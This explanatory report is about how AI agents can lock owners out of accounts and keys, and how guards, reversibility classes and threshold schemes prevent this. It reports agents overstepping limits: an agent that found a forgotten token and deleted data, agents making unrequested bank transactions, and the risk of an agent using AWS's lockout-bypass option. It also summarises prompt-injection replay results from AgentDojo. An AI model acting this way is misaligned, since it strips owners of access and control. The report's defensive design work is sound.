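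The objection is largely correct for PocketOS. A token that could only change domains would have prevented the deletion, whatever the agent tried. But the token's permissions don't fully explain the deletion, since the token had done no harm until an agent went looking for it. Companies that sell databases and hosting also have an interest in presenting the problem as one that better tools will fix.

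The argument for narrow permissions is weaker for lockouts. An agent that replaces administrator keys must be able to revoke them, and one that tidies up a list of administrators must be able to remove entries. Even if the owner grants only the permissions the agent needs, it can still lock the owner out by doing permitted things in the wrong order. Narrower permissions also don't prevent a missed renewal notice.

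### Agents in people's bank accounts

Consumer agents have begun to log in to people's bank accounts. Barmann (2026), in *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts*, reports that assistants such as Meta's Muse are growing in popularity and that banks are rewriting their terms to ban them.

Several large American banks announced or confirmed restrictions on AI agents in October 2026. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi doesn't allow outside agents to log in to customers' accounts or make transactions, though customers can give some approved services read-only access. Bank of America wants a person to approve any money leaving an account. It is also working with the makers of agents to avoid cases where customers can't trace money an agent has moved, as happened on a tiny scale in Cobo's test.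 JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley are also blocking outside agents.

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 22 October that some agents had apparently taken actions their users hadn't asked for, and that many banks couldn't tell whether a customer had directed an agent's activity. Her sources were mostly anonymous, and Morgan Stanley said it hadn't seen any rogue agents on its platforms. The scale is also unclear. Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026) quotes the chief executive of the brokerage Charles Schwab, who gets a daily count of blocked agents and says it's "not many".

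Banks may have a financial motive as well as a security one. Albu notes that lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle savings to accounts paying more interest, which would benefit customers and cost banks money. The security concern is still reasonable, because a bank that can't distinguish an agent from a thief must either let both in or lock both out.

A customer who gives an agent their password risks having the account blocked, and may have trouble disputing what the agent did. A person in the industry told Dunya News that banks can't treat the agent's transactions as unauthorised if the customer shared the login. A permanent lockout is much less likely, because the bank has checked its customers' identities and keeps its own record of their money. Mills reports that banks are already planning how to restore customers' access quickly if an agent causes serious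 trouble.

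## Which checks can stop an action before the loss of access is final?

A bank can usually restore a customer's access after an agent's mistake. When nobody can restore access, somebody has to catch the mistake before it takes effect. Saving a copy of everything before the agent starts often doesn't help with lost access.

### Why snapshots don't restore access

A snapshot saves the contents of a disk or database at one moment. Restoring it brings back those contents but changes nothing outside the machine. Suppose an agent revokes a cloud token, gives up a domain and cancels a phone number, and the owner then restores yesterday's snapshot. The token is back in its file, but the cloud service still rejects it. The settings again list the old domain and phone number, which other people may now hold.

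*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) separates what an agent remembers from what it has changed in the world. Anyone can restore the agent's memory of a conversation to an earlier point, because it is only data. How far the agent's changes to the world can be undone depends on what it did. An agent that goes back to an earlier point in its conversation may also forget that it revoked a token.

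Restoring a snapshot can even cause a lockout. Waghmare and Sufi, whose conditions for exact restoration appeared at the start, tested what happens when someone else edits a file after an agent has. Restoring the whole file erased the other person's work in all eight cases. Restoring it only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit preserved that work. If the later edit saved a new password, the first method would bring back the old password and delete what may be the only copy of the one the website now accepts.

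Undoing an action often takes preparation as well. In *CoAgent*, each tool has a step that runs before the action and saves whatever is needed to reverse it. The system deletes the saved material once the agent's session is complete, so it can't be used to reverse a mistake discovered after that. The approach also can't protect an encryption key that AWS generated, because AWS doesn't let customers export a copy.

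*Task-State Governance* (2026), a paper on agents that operate ordinary apps, proposes an undo screen that marks the steps it can't reverse, such as deleting an account's archives. This is sensible, since an "undo" button could otherwise make people less careful.

### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi propose classifying an agent's actions by how hard they are to undo, then using each action's class to decide whether the agent may take it. The examples in the table illustrate how the classes apply to access.

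| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act | Listing the administrators |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state | Act, then notify the owner | Editing a private settings file after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A further step at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | Cancelling a paid subscription that the owner can restart for a fee |
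| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Removing someone's administrator rights |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing would work | Never act without explicit permission | Destroying the only copy of a key |

An action's worst effect determines its class, and an action the software doesn't recognise counts as R4. R3 includes changes to access and credentials, so an agent following these rules would have to ask before revoking a key or removing an administrator.

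Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. They put 333 tools in R0 (changes nothing), 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4 (irreversible). More than half of the tools that change anything are therefore in R4.

Toolmakers can also attach hints to their tools, for instance that a tool only reads data or may destroy it. Waghmare and Sufi could translate these hints into classes for 481 tools, and for 118 of them the result differed from their own label. An agent relying on the hints would have gone ahead with 20 tools where the labels require approval, and asked for approval unnecessarily for 41. No hint covers actions that can be reversed at a cost, so the translation never produces R2, the class for such actions.

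### How the classes performed on recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi went through recordings of 2,158 earlier runs to see how often such rules would interrupt an agent. The recordings came from AgentDojo, which hides malicious instructions in material that an agent reads, and tau-squared-bench, which simulates customer service. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of them.

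Their guard would have asked for approval before the harmful action in all 29 runs. A simpler rule, which asks before the agent writes anything, would have done so in 18 of them. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the guard needed only slightly more approvals than the simpler rule, 1,904 compared with 1,895.

All 11 extra catches depend on how the guard treats visits to web pages. An agent that has read private data can leak it by putting it into a web address and visiting that address, so the guard counts such a visit as a possible disclosure unless the owner has approved the site. When Waghmare and Sufi counted web visits as ordinary reading, the guard caught 18 attacks, the same number as the simple rule. This is useful evidence about leaks, but we can learn little from it about lockouts. Waghmare and Sufi list revoked access and changed permissions among the things they didn't test.

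The recordings all come from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which may make different mistakes from current models. Nobody stopped the agents, so the replay can't show what they would have done after a refusal. Both rules require many approvals. Of 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have gone through the guard without an approval request. An owner who gets that many requests may start approving them without reading them.

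The labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi wrote with AI help. Sufi reviewed 150 of them and gave ratings for 148, of which 75 matched the draft. Sufi made 139 of these ratings by approving an AI's suggestions in batches, so this wasn't an independent check. Where the ratings differed, Sufi's was usually higher. Sufi agreed with only one of the 31 R1 labels and moved 20 of the 33 R3 tools in the sample up to R4. If Sufi's ratings are right, the drafts overstate what people can undo, including in the class that covers access.

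### Looking for a way back

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks whether each change can be reversed before an agent makes it, rather than giving each tool a fixed class. The software looks for a series of steps that would undo the change, using a handwritten list of which tools undo which and the current contents of the database. Each step gets a score between 0 and 1, with 0 for a step that nobody can reverse, and the series gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. The software refuses the action if it finds no complete series or if the series scores below 0.80.

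Kang and colleagues tried this with six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks. The average task score rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type. Four models did better on airline tasks, but five did worse on retail tasks. The software blocked many returns and exchanges, which shoppers may have been entitled to request.

It isn't clear that searching for a way to undo an action helped at all. In one test on airline tasks, Kang and colleagues removed most of the rules, and the resulting version refused almost every change. It raised the task score by 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for the full version. They acknowledge that they haven't shown an advantage over simply refusing, and that a higher task score doesn't measure prevented harm.

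Waghmare and Sufi's fixed classes are easier to apply, and a request for approval does less damage than a refusal when the action is legitimate. But POLAR's rules have one advantage for preventing lockouts, which is that they can depend on the current state. For example, a rule could treat removing an administrator as reversible only while another administrator remains. Kang and colleagues didn't test such a rule.

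### Deleting the second administrator

Suppose a company's cloud account has two administrators, Ana and Ben, and an agent deletes Ben's login. Ana can create it again, so no harm is done. If the agent then sends the same request with Ana's name in place of Ben's, her login is deleted too, and nobody can restore either login without the provider's help.

Any fixed class for deleting an administrator is wrong for one of these deletions. If the class is R1, the agent can lock the company out without asking. If it is R3, the company's owner gets two requests that look equally routine and may approve both. Zhai and colleagues give setting and unsetting a flag as an example of a reversible action. Removing the last administrator's rights also removes the right to restore them, even though administrator rights look like such a flag.

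Checking the current state isn't always enough. Two agents working at the same time might each see two administrators and each delete a different one, leaving none, even though both checks were correct when they ran. To prevent this, the system has to check and delete in a single step that no other change can interrupt. The provider is in the best position to do that because every request goes through its computers.

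### A check for the last recovery path

A better check looks at what the owner could still do after the action. It uses the same calculation as for Ruth's accounts, which starts from what a person has left and works out everything they can open:

1. List what the owner could use without the agent, such as devices, printed codes and colleagues who can sign in. Leave out anything that only the agent has, and any recovery path that nobody has tested recently.
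2. Change the list as the proposed action would, along with any other changes already under way.
3. Work out whether the owner could still get in.
4. If so, find the smallest number of further losses that would lock the owner out.

The agent should refuse an action that would leave the owner unable to get in. If one more loss after the action would lock the owner out, the agent should ask first. If it would take two or more, this check gives no reason to stop.

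Leaving passwords aside, say Ana signs in with a security key and Ben with his phone. The provider can also send a reset link to a shared mailbox, but opening that mailbox requires a code from Ben's phone. Ben is leaving the company and taking his phone. An agent has to remove his login and replace Ana's worn-out key.

| Proposed step | Ways in afterwards | Fewest losses that lock the company out | Decision |
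|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | Ana, Ben, reset link | Two: Ana's key and Ben's phone | |
| Remove Ben | Ana | One: Ana's key | Ask |
| Unregister Ana's old key, with Ben gone and no new key yet | None | None needed | Refuse |

Two of the company's three apparent ways into the account depend on Ben's phone, so the company loses the reset link when he leaves. A check that only counted the ways in listed on the settings page would miss this.

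The agent can do both jobs safely in a different order:

| Proposed step | Ways in afterwards | Fewest losses that lock the company out | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add Carla with her own key, and test her login | Ana, Ben, Carla, reset link | Three | Go ahead |
| Remove Ben | Ana, Carla | Two | Go ahead |
| Register Ana's new key and test it | Ana with either key, Carla | Three | Go ahead |
| Unregister Ana's old key | Ana with the new key, Carla | Two | Go ahead |

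The check also improves approval requests. Telling a busy owner that deleting Ben's login would leave Ana's key as the only way in is much more useful than just asking whether to delete the login.

Its main weakness is that somebody has to know what depends on what. If nobody had recorded that the mailbox needs Ben's phone, the check would have counted the reset link as a separate way in and allowed the agent to remove him. The result also goes out of date, for example when a rented phone number or a domain lapses, so it makes sense to repeat the check regularly, even if no agent is about to change anything.

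### Checks that already exist

Some services already have a simple check that counts administrators. GitLab's *Design*, a proposal for a code-sharing service, would prevent an organisation's only owner from leaving or deleting their account until they appoint another. An organisation could still be left with one owner whom nobody can reach, so GitHub's *Maintaining ownership continuity for your organization* recommends at least two owners.

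Microsoft Entra, a service that manages employees' logins, has a similar check. It won't delete the last Global Administrator account, the type with the highest level of authority. But many companies copy accounts into Entra from a directory on their own servers, and Entra can't stop someone from deleting or disabling the original account there.

A company can also be locked out while several people still hold the administrator role, so a check that counts administrators would miss the problem. In Entra, people can hold the role in an inactive form and need a colleague's approval each time they activate it. If the company hasn't named any approvers, active administrators approve the requests. If there are no active administrators either, nobody can activate the role.

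Microsoft advises companies to keep at least two emergency accounts and to test at least every 90 days that these accounts can sign in and do administrative work. It also warns against including them in automatic clean-ups of unused credentials. That warning matters even more for AI agents, because a good emergency account is rarely used and so looks abandoned.

Some checks are skipped when a program gives the commands instead of a person. cryptsetup, a disk-encryption tool for Linux, lets a disk have several passphrases. Removing the last one makes the disk permanently inaccessible, so the tool asks for confirmation first. It doesn't ask in batch mode, which is meant for scripts, and it switches to batch mode automatically when it receives the passphrase through standard input, as it often does from another program. An agent working on the command line could easily bypass the confirmation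 this way without meaning to. Requiring a special option to remove the last passphrase would be safer for agents than relying on a confirmation question.

### How AWS refuses a lockout, and how to override it

Each encryption key in AWS has a policy that sets out who may use the key and who may manage it. According to AWS's *PutKeyPolicy*, AWS rejects a new policy unless it lets whoever is submitting it change the policy again later. Someone who accidentally leaves themselves out gets an error message and can correct the mistake.

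The request can include an option called BypassPolicyLockoutSafetyCheck, which disables the refusal. The option is off by default, and AWS warns customers not to use it indiscriminately. It has a legitimate use when a company wants a setup program to create a key and then have no further control over it. But an agent whose request fails may look for an option that makes it succeed, so owners should not let an agent use this one.

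Even with the check on, a customer can lose control of a key, because AWS runs the check only when the key's policy changes. AWS's *Default key policy* describes a policy that gives access to a single user, which AWS accepts if that user makes the request. If someone later deletes the user, nobody can manage the key, and the customer has to ask AWS support to restore access.

If an agent makes the request, a policy that leaves only the agent in control also passes the check, because the agent can still change the policy. The owner may not notice that they have lost control until somebody shuts the agent down and deletes its login.

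AWS's standard policy avoids both problems by giving control to the account as a whole, including its root user, the original login with full authority. Nobody can delete the root user without closing the account, so an owner who keeps this part of the policy can regain access to the key as long as they can still sign in as the root user.

This lockout is also less serious than deleting a key, because the key still exists and AWS can help. A refusal that people can override is probably right for a mistake the provider can fix, but deleting a key requires a stronger check.

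### Disabling before deleting

Disabling a key before destroying it, as AWS and Google both recommend, shows what still depends on the key while an administrator can re-enable it. AWS's *Determine past usage of a KMS key* tells customers to watch the logs for failed attempts to use the disabled key.

Agents could apply the same principle to most credentials and accounts by suspending a user before deleting them, or disabling a token before revoking it, if the service allows it. This won't work for something with no "off" state, such as a Bitcoin key on paper, but the owner can lock the paper away for a year before destroying it to see whether they still need it.

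An agent that disables an AWS key to find out whether anything still needs it can't rely on the key's "last used" date. AWS updates that date only when the key is used successfully, so failed attempts to use the disabled key don't change it. An agent that waits a month and looks only at the date will conclude that nobody needs the key, even if programs have been failing every day.

### What are the chances that a waiting period helps?

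A key awaiting deletion also stops working, but this reveals a mistake only if something tries to use the key before the waiting period ends.

Suppose a company uses a key once a year, at a random time. The chance that the company tries to use the key during a 30-day waiting period is 30/365, or about 8%. In the other 92% of cases, nothing fails and no alarm goes off, so the company finds out after AWS has deleted the key. With the shortest waiting period, seven days, the chance that the company tries to use the key in time is about 2%.

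The more often a company uses a key, the more likely it is that an attempt will fail while the key is unusable. If the key is unusable for w days and the company tries to use it n times a year at random, independent times, the chance of at least one failed attempt is 1 − (1 − w/365)^n.

| Days the key is unusable | One use a year | Four uses a year | Twelve uses a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2% | 7% | 21% |
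| 30 | 8% | 29% | 64% |
| 90 | 25% | 68% | 97% |
| 365 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Keys are rarely used at random times. If an annual job runs on 2 January, a 30-day wait that starts in mid-December will reveal the need for the key, but one that starts in February won't. The 8% is an average for someone who doesn't know the schedule, and an agent looking for savings probably doesn't usually know it.

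The figure also assumes that somebody notices the failure and acts on it. A team that needs three days to respond has only 27 days of a 30-day wait, which lowers the chance to 7.4%. With a seven-day wait, the same delay lowers it from about 2% to 1%. Customers can set an alarm for attempted uses, but someone has to watch for it. According to AWS's *Create an alarm that detects use of a KMS key pending deletion*, the email it sends doesn't name the key, so someone also has to find the key in the logs.

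### How to improve the odds

The simplest improvement is to leave the key disabled for longer before scheduling its deletion. AWS limits the waiting period for deletion to 30 days, but a key can stay disabled indefinitely. Disabling it for 335 days and then scheduling its deletion with a 30-day wait covers a full year. This raises the chance that a yearly use of the key will occur before the deletion is final from 8% to 100%. For a key that costs a dollar a month, the extra time costs about $11.

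Checking a key's past use is quicker than waiting to see whether anyone still needs it. On 23 April 2026, AWS began recording the last use of each key in most regions. By early December, these records covered about seven and a half months, so they would show the last use of our once-a-year key in about 62% of cases. Adding a 30-day wait brings the total to about 70%. From late April 2027, the records will cover a whole year, so they should always show the last use of a once-a-year key. Until then, an empty record for an older key doesn't show that nobody uses it. Customers who kept their own logs from before April 2026 can also search those.

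A customer can also set a rule that has AWS block anyone from disabling a recently used key or scheduling its deletion. AWS's example rule covers keys used in the past 365 days. This would stop an agent that had permission to delete keys but hadn't checked when the key was last used. If the agent also had permission to change the key's policy, though, it could remove the rule.

The rule, as AWS wrote it, blocks disabling a key as well as deleting it, so an administrator who wanted to stop an intruder from using a key in active use would first have to edit the policy. Blocking only deletion would avoid this and would also let people disable a key as a test, which AWS recommends.

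Waiting periods and reviews of past use are unreliable checks before deleting a key that protects a disk, because a server doesn't need the key while the disk stays attached. AWS points out that such a disk can run for months or years without any recorded use of the key.

For disks, it is better to search for what depends on the key. AWS tells customers to make sure that no disk or snapshot uses a key before they delete the key, however long ago it was last recorded as used. They can check this the same day, because the cloud service lists which key each disk and snapshot uses. There may be no such list for files that a company encrypted itself and stored elsewhere. Without one, someone has to find the oldest archives and try to open them while the key still works.

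## How can lockout be prevented without making theft easier?

Some mistakes will get past every check, so an owner also needs a spare way in. The simplest is a second copy of the key. Suppose that each year an owner has a 2% chance of losing any one copy, a thief has a 1% chance of stealing it, and what happens to one copy doesn't affect the other. With two copies, the chance of losing both, and therefore access, is 0.04%. But a thief needs only one of them, so the chance of theft nearly doubles, to 1.99%.

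Other recovery paths involve the same trade-off between preventing lockout and preventing theft, and theft is a large part of the problem. *Secure User-friendly Blockchain Modular Wallet Design Using Android & OP-TEE* (2025) cites an analysis in which compromised private keys accounted for 43.8% of all stolen cryptocurrency funds. That figure includes thefts from exchanges, so we can't infer much from it about an individual's risk.

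A threshold scheme can reduce both risks at once. The owner has n separately held keys, and any k of them are enough to act. The table uses the same 2% and 1% for each key.

| Keys needed | Chance of lockout in a year | Chance of theft in a year |
|---|---|---|
| The only key | 2% | 1% |
| Either of two | 0.04% | 2% |
| Both of two | 4% | 0.01% |
| All three | 5.9% | 0.0001% |
| Any two of three | 0.12% | 0.03% |
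| Any three of five | 0.008% | 0.001% |

Requiring all three keys makes theft very unlikely, but lockout becomes almost three times as likely as with one key, because losing any one key locks the owner out. Requiring any two of the three makes both lockout and theft less likely than with a single key. If each key has a 2% chance of being lost, the chance of losing at least two is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or about 0.12%. The same calculation with a 1% chance of theft per key gives about 0.03%.

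The table assumes that a thief copies a key and leaves the original with the owner. If the thief takes the only copy instead, the chance of lockout when access requires two of three keys rises to about 0.26%.

### Secret sharing and multi-signature wallets

Secret sharing splits one secret into pieces. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known method in 1979, and its two-of-three version uses a straight line. Suppose the secret is 42. The software picks a random slope, say 17, so the line starts at a height of 42 and rises by 17 with each step. The shares are 59, 76 and 93, the line's heights after one, two and three steps.

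Between the first and third shares, the line rises by 34 in two steps, or 17 per step, so someone with both can work out that it must have started at 59 − 17 = 42. Someone with only one share can draw a line through it from any starting height, so they can't tell which height is right. Real software does the arithmetic with remainders after dividing by a large prime number, because ordinary numbers would give away some hints. For three-of-five, the software uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

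A multi-signature wallet has several complete private keys, and moving its coins requires signatures from a set number of them. Bitcoin has had standard support for this since 2012, according to River.

With secret sharing, the shares have to be combined on one computer, where malware can steal the whole secret. People with keys to a multi-signature wallet can each sign on their own device, so no device ever holds enough keys to spend the coins. But secret sharing works for any secret, including a master password or a disk recovery key, while a multi-signature wallet needs a system that can check several signatures.

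The two methods also differ when someone with a share or key becomes untrustworthy. Making new shares of the same secret doesn't cancel the old ones, because anyone with two old shares can still recover it. The owner has to change the secret itself or make sure the other holders destroy their old shares. With a multi-signature wallet, the owner can move the coins to a new wallet with different keys.

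Spending from a typical two-of-three multi-signature Bitcoin wallet takes two private keys but all three public keys, because the address is a hash of a rule that lists them. An owner who loses one device and never recorded its public key may be unable to spend, even with the other two private keys. Every backup should therefore include all the wallet's public keys, which a thief can't use to spend anything.

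### How many keys are best?

*On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design* (Eyal, 2021) calculates which combinations of keys fail least often. Each key can be safe, lost (nobody has it), leaked (the owner and a thief both have it) or stolen (only the thief has it). *A Taxonomy of Access Control* (Schneier, 2022) applies the same four states to accounts.

A wallet fails if the owner can't spend the coins or if a thief can. Eyal counts it as a failure even if both can, because they could keep outbidding each other on fees to get their transaction accepted first.

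An owner with two keys is sometimes better off using only one. Suppose each key has a 2% chance of loss, a 1% chance of a leak and a 2% chance of theft. A single key fails 5% of the time. Accepting either of two keys raises that to about 6%, since a thief needs only one. Requiring both raises it to about 8%, since the owner then needs both. Using one key is safer than either two-key arrangement whenever the chance of theft is greater than the difference between the chances of loss and of a leak.

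Adding a third key makes failure much less likely. With those probabilities, a two-of-three wallet fails only about 0.6% of the time, and Eyal found it to be the best of the 18 possible three-key wallets in many realistic settings. A fourth key adds nothing, though, if theft is the only danger. A thief who takes two of the four keys can spend the money if the wallet requires two, and locks the owner out if it requires three.

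Using more keys can be safer than using fewer, more reliable ones. In one of Eyal's comparisons, a setup with seven keys, each with a 3% chance of loss, failed about a tenth as often as a setup with three keys, each with a 1% chance of loss. Every key in both setups also had a 1% chance of theft.

Even a credential that people often lose can help. Mouallem and Eyal (2023), in *Asynchronous Authentication*, found that adding a few such credentials to a wallet with good keys can make failure less likely by orders of magnitude. For example, suppose the owner of a single key memorises a long random passphrase that also opens the wallet. If the owner has a 30% chance of forgetting it and a thief has a one in 10,000 chance of getting it, the chance of lockout falls from 2% to 0.6%, while the chance of theft rises from 1% to 1.01%.

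The probabilities are the weak point of this analysis. Eyal wrote in 2021 that user studies to measure them were "critically missing". He also assumed that keys fail independently, which is often untrue.

### Keys that fail together

An owner who keeps three keys in one house can lose them all in one fire. Three devices from one manufacturer may share a flaw that exposes every key. The next table adds such shared causes to the two-of-three scheme.

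| What the keys share | Chance of lockout | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.12% | 0.03% |
| A house with a 0.5% chance of a fire that destroys all three | 0.62% | 0.03% |
| A manufacturer with a 0.5% chance of a flaw that exposes all three | 0.12% | 0.53% |
| An AI agent that holds two of them and loses or leaks both together | 2% | 1% |

The fire makes lockout about five times as likely, and the manufacturer's flaw makes theft about 18 times as likely. When one agent holds two of the three keys, the scheme is no better than a single key. Acting takes two keys, so the risks of lockout and theft depend only on what happens to the agent.

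Giving the keys to different people doesn't guarantee that they are independently protected. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, in *REACTIVE*, discuss elections in which several trustees each hold part of the key to the encrypted votes. The trustees typically run the same software, and many just press the buttons they're told to press. One corrupted program could leak every part of the key while everything looked normal on screen.

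### The cryptographers' election

Members of the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) voted from 17 October to 16 November 2025 to fill seven posts, using Helios, an online system that encrypts ballots. IACR (2025) explained that three members of the election committee each held part of the key, so that no two of them could work together to read individual votes. Decrypting the result required all three parts, so it became impossible when one trustee, Moti Yung, lost his and nobody had a spare.

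In this kind of scheme, each trustee creates a private key and publishes the matching public key. The system combines the three public keys into one, which voters' computers use to encrypt the ballots. The private key for decrypting the result is the sum of the trustees' private keys, but nobody ever has to calculate it. Benaloh and colleagues like the scheme's simplicity, because a knowledgeable trustee can check the few lines of code on the spot. They warn that it's more fragile than a single key. If each trustee had a 2% chance of losing a key, about one election in 17 would fail.

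IACR cancelled the result and held the election again from 21 November to 20 December. Turner reports in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* that IACR moved to a two-of-three threshold and promised clearer written procedures for trustees. Yung resigned as a trustee, and Michel Abdalla replaced him. The second election seems to have worked, since IACR's list of directors includes a president whose term began in 2026.

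A reader commenting on Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) pointed out that if the purpose of three keys was to stop two trustees from colluding, the new two-of-three threshold defeats it. heise online's *WTF* similarly says that IACR had seen collusion as a much greater risk than locking itself out.

The old rule was more defensible than the jokes about it suggested, because an organisation can rerun an election, as IACR did, but cannot make a vote secret again once two trustees have read it. Another reader suggested requiring three of five keys, which might be a better compromise. No two trustees could read the votes, and the election would survive the loss of two keys. However, ten different groups of three could collude, instead of one under the old rule.

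A two-of-three scheme doesn't necessarily require new cryptography. Benaloh and colleagues describe three trustees sitting around a table, each giving a copy of their key to the person on their left. Each trustee then has two keys, and any two trustees together have all three.

Full threshold schemes are harder to set up because the trustees have to exchange secret shares, sometimes over several rounds, and the code is too long to check on the spot. One speaker in Security Cryptography Whatever's *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025) remarked that "No one has ever made anything easier by introducing threshold cryptography", which is a fair warning to anyone who plans to split a key among relatives.

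### Other ways back in

Most people will never run a threshold scheme themselves, but they can often get some of the same protection from a provider or from people they know.

| Arrangement | What it protects against | Whom the owner has to trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key escrow, where a provider keeps a copy | Losing every copy at home | The provider and its staff | Anyone who fools or compels the provider gets the key |
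| Recovery through chosen friends | Losing one's own key | The friends, not to collude | Friends move away, die or lose their own phones |
| Sealed emergency account | Losing the normal administrator logins | Whoever can open the safe | It looks abandoned, so someone may delete it |
| Inheritance contact | Death | The contact, and whoever checks the death | It usually doesn't help a living owner |
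| Delayed recovery that the owner can veto | Theft of a recovery credential | The system that sends the alert and enforces the wait | The owner may miss the alert |

Escrow suits people who are more likely to lose a key than to be robbed by a company. River, which runs an exchange and so has an interest in saying this, argues that much of the world isn't ready to look after its own keys. But its report also estimates that exchange employees have stolen about $2.6 billion from customers since 2020. River also describes collaborative custody, in which the customer keeps a controlling share of the keys. In a two-of-three version, the customer could hold two keys and a company the third. The company can then help a customer who loses a key, but it can't spend anything alone.

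Recovery through friends works best if they can only approve a replacement key and never hold the key itself. The friends don't have to be very reliable, because the owner needs them only after losing the key. Suppose any three of five friends can approve a replacement, and each has a 20% chance of being unreachable. The owner would fail to get enough approvals about 5.8% of the time. Since the owner has only a 2% chance of needing them, the chance of lockout is about 0.12%, the same as with two-of-three keys. If a thief has a 5% chance of fooling each friend, independently, recovery through friends adds about 0.12 percentage points to the chance of theft. But a thief with a convincing story might fool several of them, especially if they know and trust each other.

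An inheritance contact is someone the owner names to receive an account's data after the owner dies. Apple's version requires a death certificate and an access key that the owner creates. The contact doesn't get saved passwords, so the owner still needs another way to pass on a cryptocurrency key.

Delayed recovery lets someone request access with a recovery credential but makes them wait, perhaps for a week, while the system alerts the owner. An owner who has lost the main credential waits out the delay. If a thief made the request, the owner can cancel it. Suppose the spare copy from the start of this section works only after such a delay, and the owner misses one alert in ten. The spare then adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of theft instead of almost a full point, and the chance of lockout stays at 0.04%.

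The delay helps only if the system can wait long enough for the owner to answer. Mouallem and Eyal proved that when there's no limit on how long the real owner's reply might take, extra messages add no security beyond checking credentials. That rules out a veto for a quick login or a small payment, but a week is a reasonable wait for replacing a lost key. The veto also needs protection, since a thief with the owner's everyday login could otherwise cancel every genuine recovery request.

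### Do people set these up and test them?

There seems to be little good evidence on how many people use these arrangements, and even less on how many have tested them. In the surveys described earlier, few Google users had backup codes, and few users of an encrypted email service had saved their recovery code in more than one place. Having a code doesn't show that it still works or that its owner could find it.

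Testing matters more the longer an owner leaves the keys alone. If nobody checks them for ten years, a 2% yearly risk of loss adds up to an 18% chance that each key is gone. A two-of-three setup then has an 8.8% chance of lockout. An owner who tests all three keys every year and replaces any that are missing has only a 1.2% chance of lockout over the same ten years.

A test can't show whether a thief has copied a key. Over ten years, the chance that thieves copy at least two of the three keys is about 2.6%. Replacing the whole set every year would cut that to about 0.3%, but a mistake during any replacement could cause a lockout. Most people are probably better off testing every year and replacing the keys only after a suspected theft or a change of holder.

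### What an agent can safely hold

In a threshold scheme, an AI agent should hold fewer keys than the threshold, so that it can't act alone, and people should hold at least as many as the threshold, so that they can act without it. The agent can have one key in a two-of-three scheme, but it shouldn't have any in a two-of-two scheme, because the owner would lose access if the agent lost its key.

Even a careless agent can hold one of three keys without much harm. Suppose its key has a 20% chance of loss and a 20% chance of theft each year, while two people look after the others as before. The chance of lockout is about 0.8% and the chance of theft about 0.4%, both still lower than for one carefully kept key. But once the agent has lost its key, losing either of the other two would cause lockout, so someone needs to notice the loss and replace the key quickly.

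Most accounts don't support threshold schemes, but the owner can divide the credentials in a similar way.

| Credential | Who should hold it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only login | Agent | It can't change anything, though it can still leak data |
| Token that expires and covers one job | Agent | A person can issue another |
| One key of a two-of-three wallet | Agent, if people hold the other two | Neither loss nor theft of this key is enough |
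| Backup codes, recovery phrases and emergency logins | People, away from any machine the agent uses | They're needed when the agent has failed |
| Control of the recovery email, phone number and domain | People | Whoever controls these can reset the rest |
| The right to change recovery details or remove the last other administrator | People | An agent with this right could cancel all the other protections |

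The agent also shouldn't be the only one to read security alerts. If it misfiles a recovery warning as advertising, the owner loses the chance to stop a theft.

Recovery credentials are worth keeping with people because an agent's crash or bad decision is unlikely to also destroy a printed code in a drawer. People aren't necessarily more careful than agents, and Yung lost his key despite being an expert in this kind of cryptography. The protection disappears if the owner photographs the code and saves the picture where the agent can find it, as the PocketOS agent found a forgotten token.

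Under this division, an agent can't repair a broken administrator login at three in the morning unless someone is awake to approve it, so a company may have to pay someone to be on call. The agent can still replace everyday keys by itself, as long as it has no access to the emergency account that people would use if the replacement went wrong.

Agents could be especially useful for the testing that people neglect. Once a year, an agent could send each keyholder a new random message to sign, then check the signatures against the public keys. This would show which private keys still work without the agent seeing them. For an emergency account, the agent could ask someone to sign in and then look for the login in the provider's records, which requires only read access.
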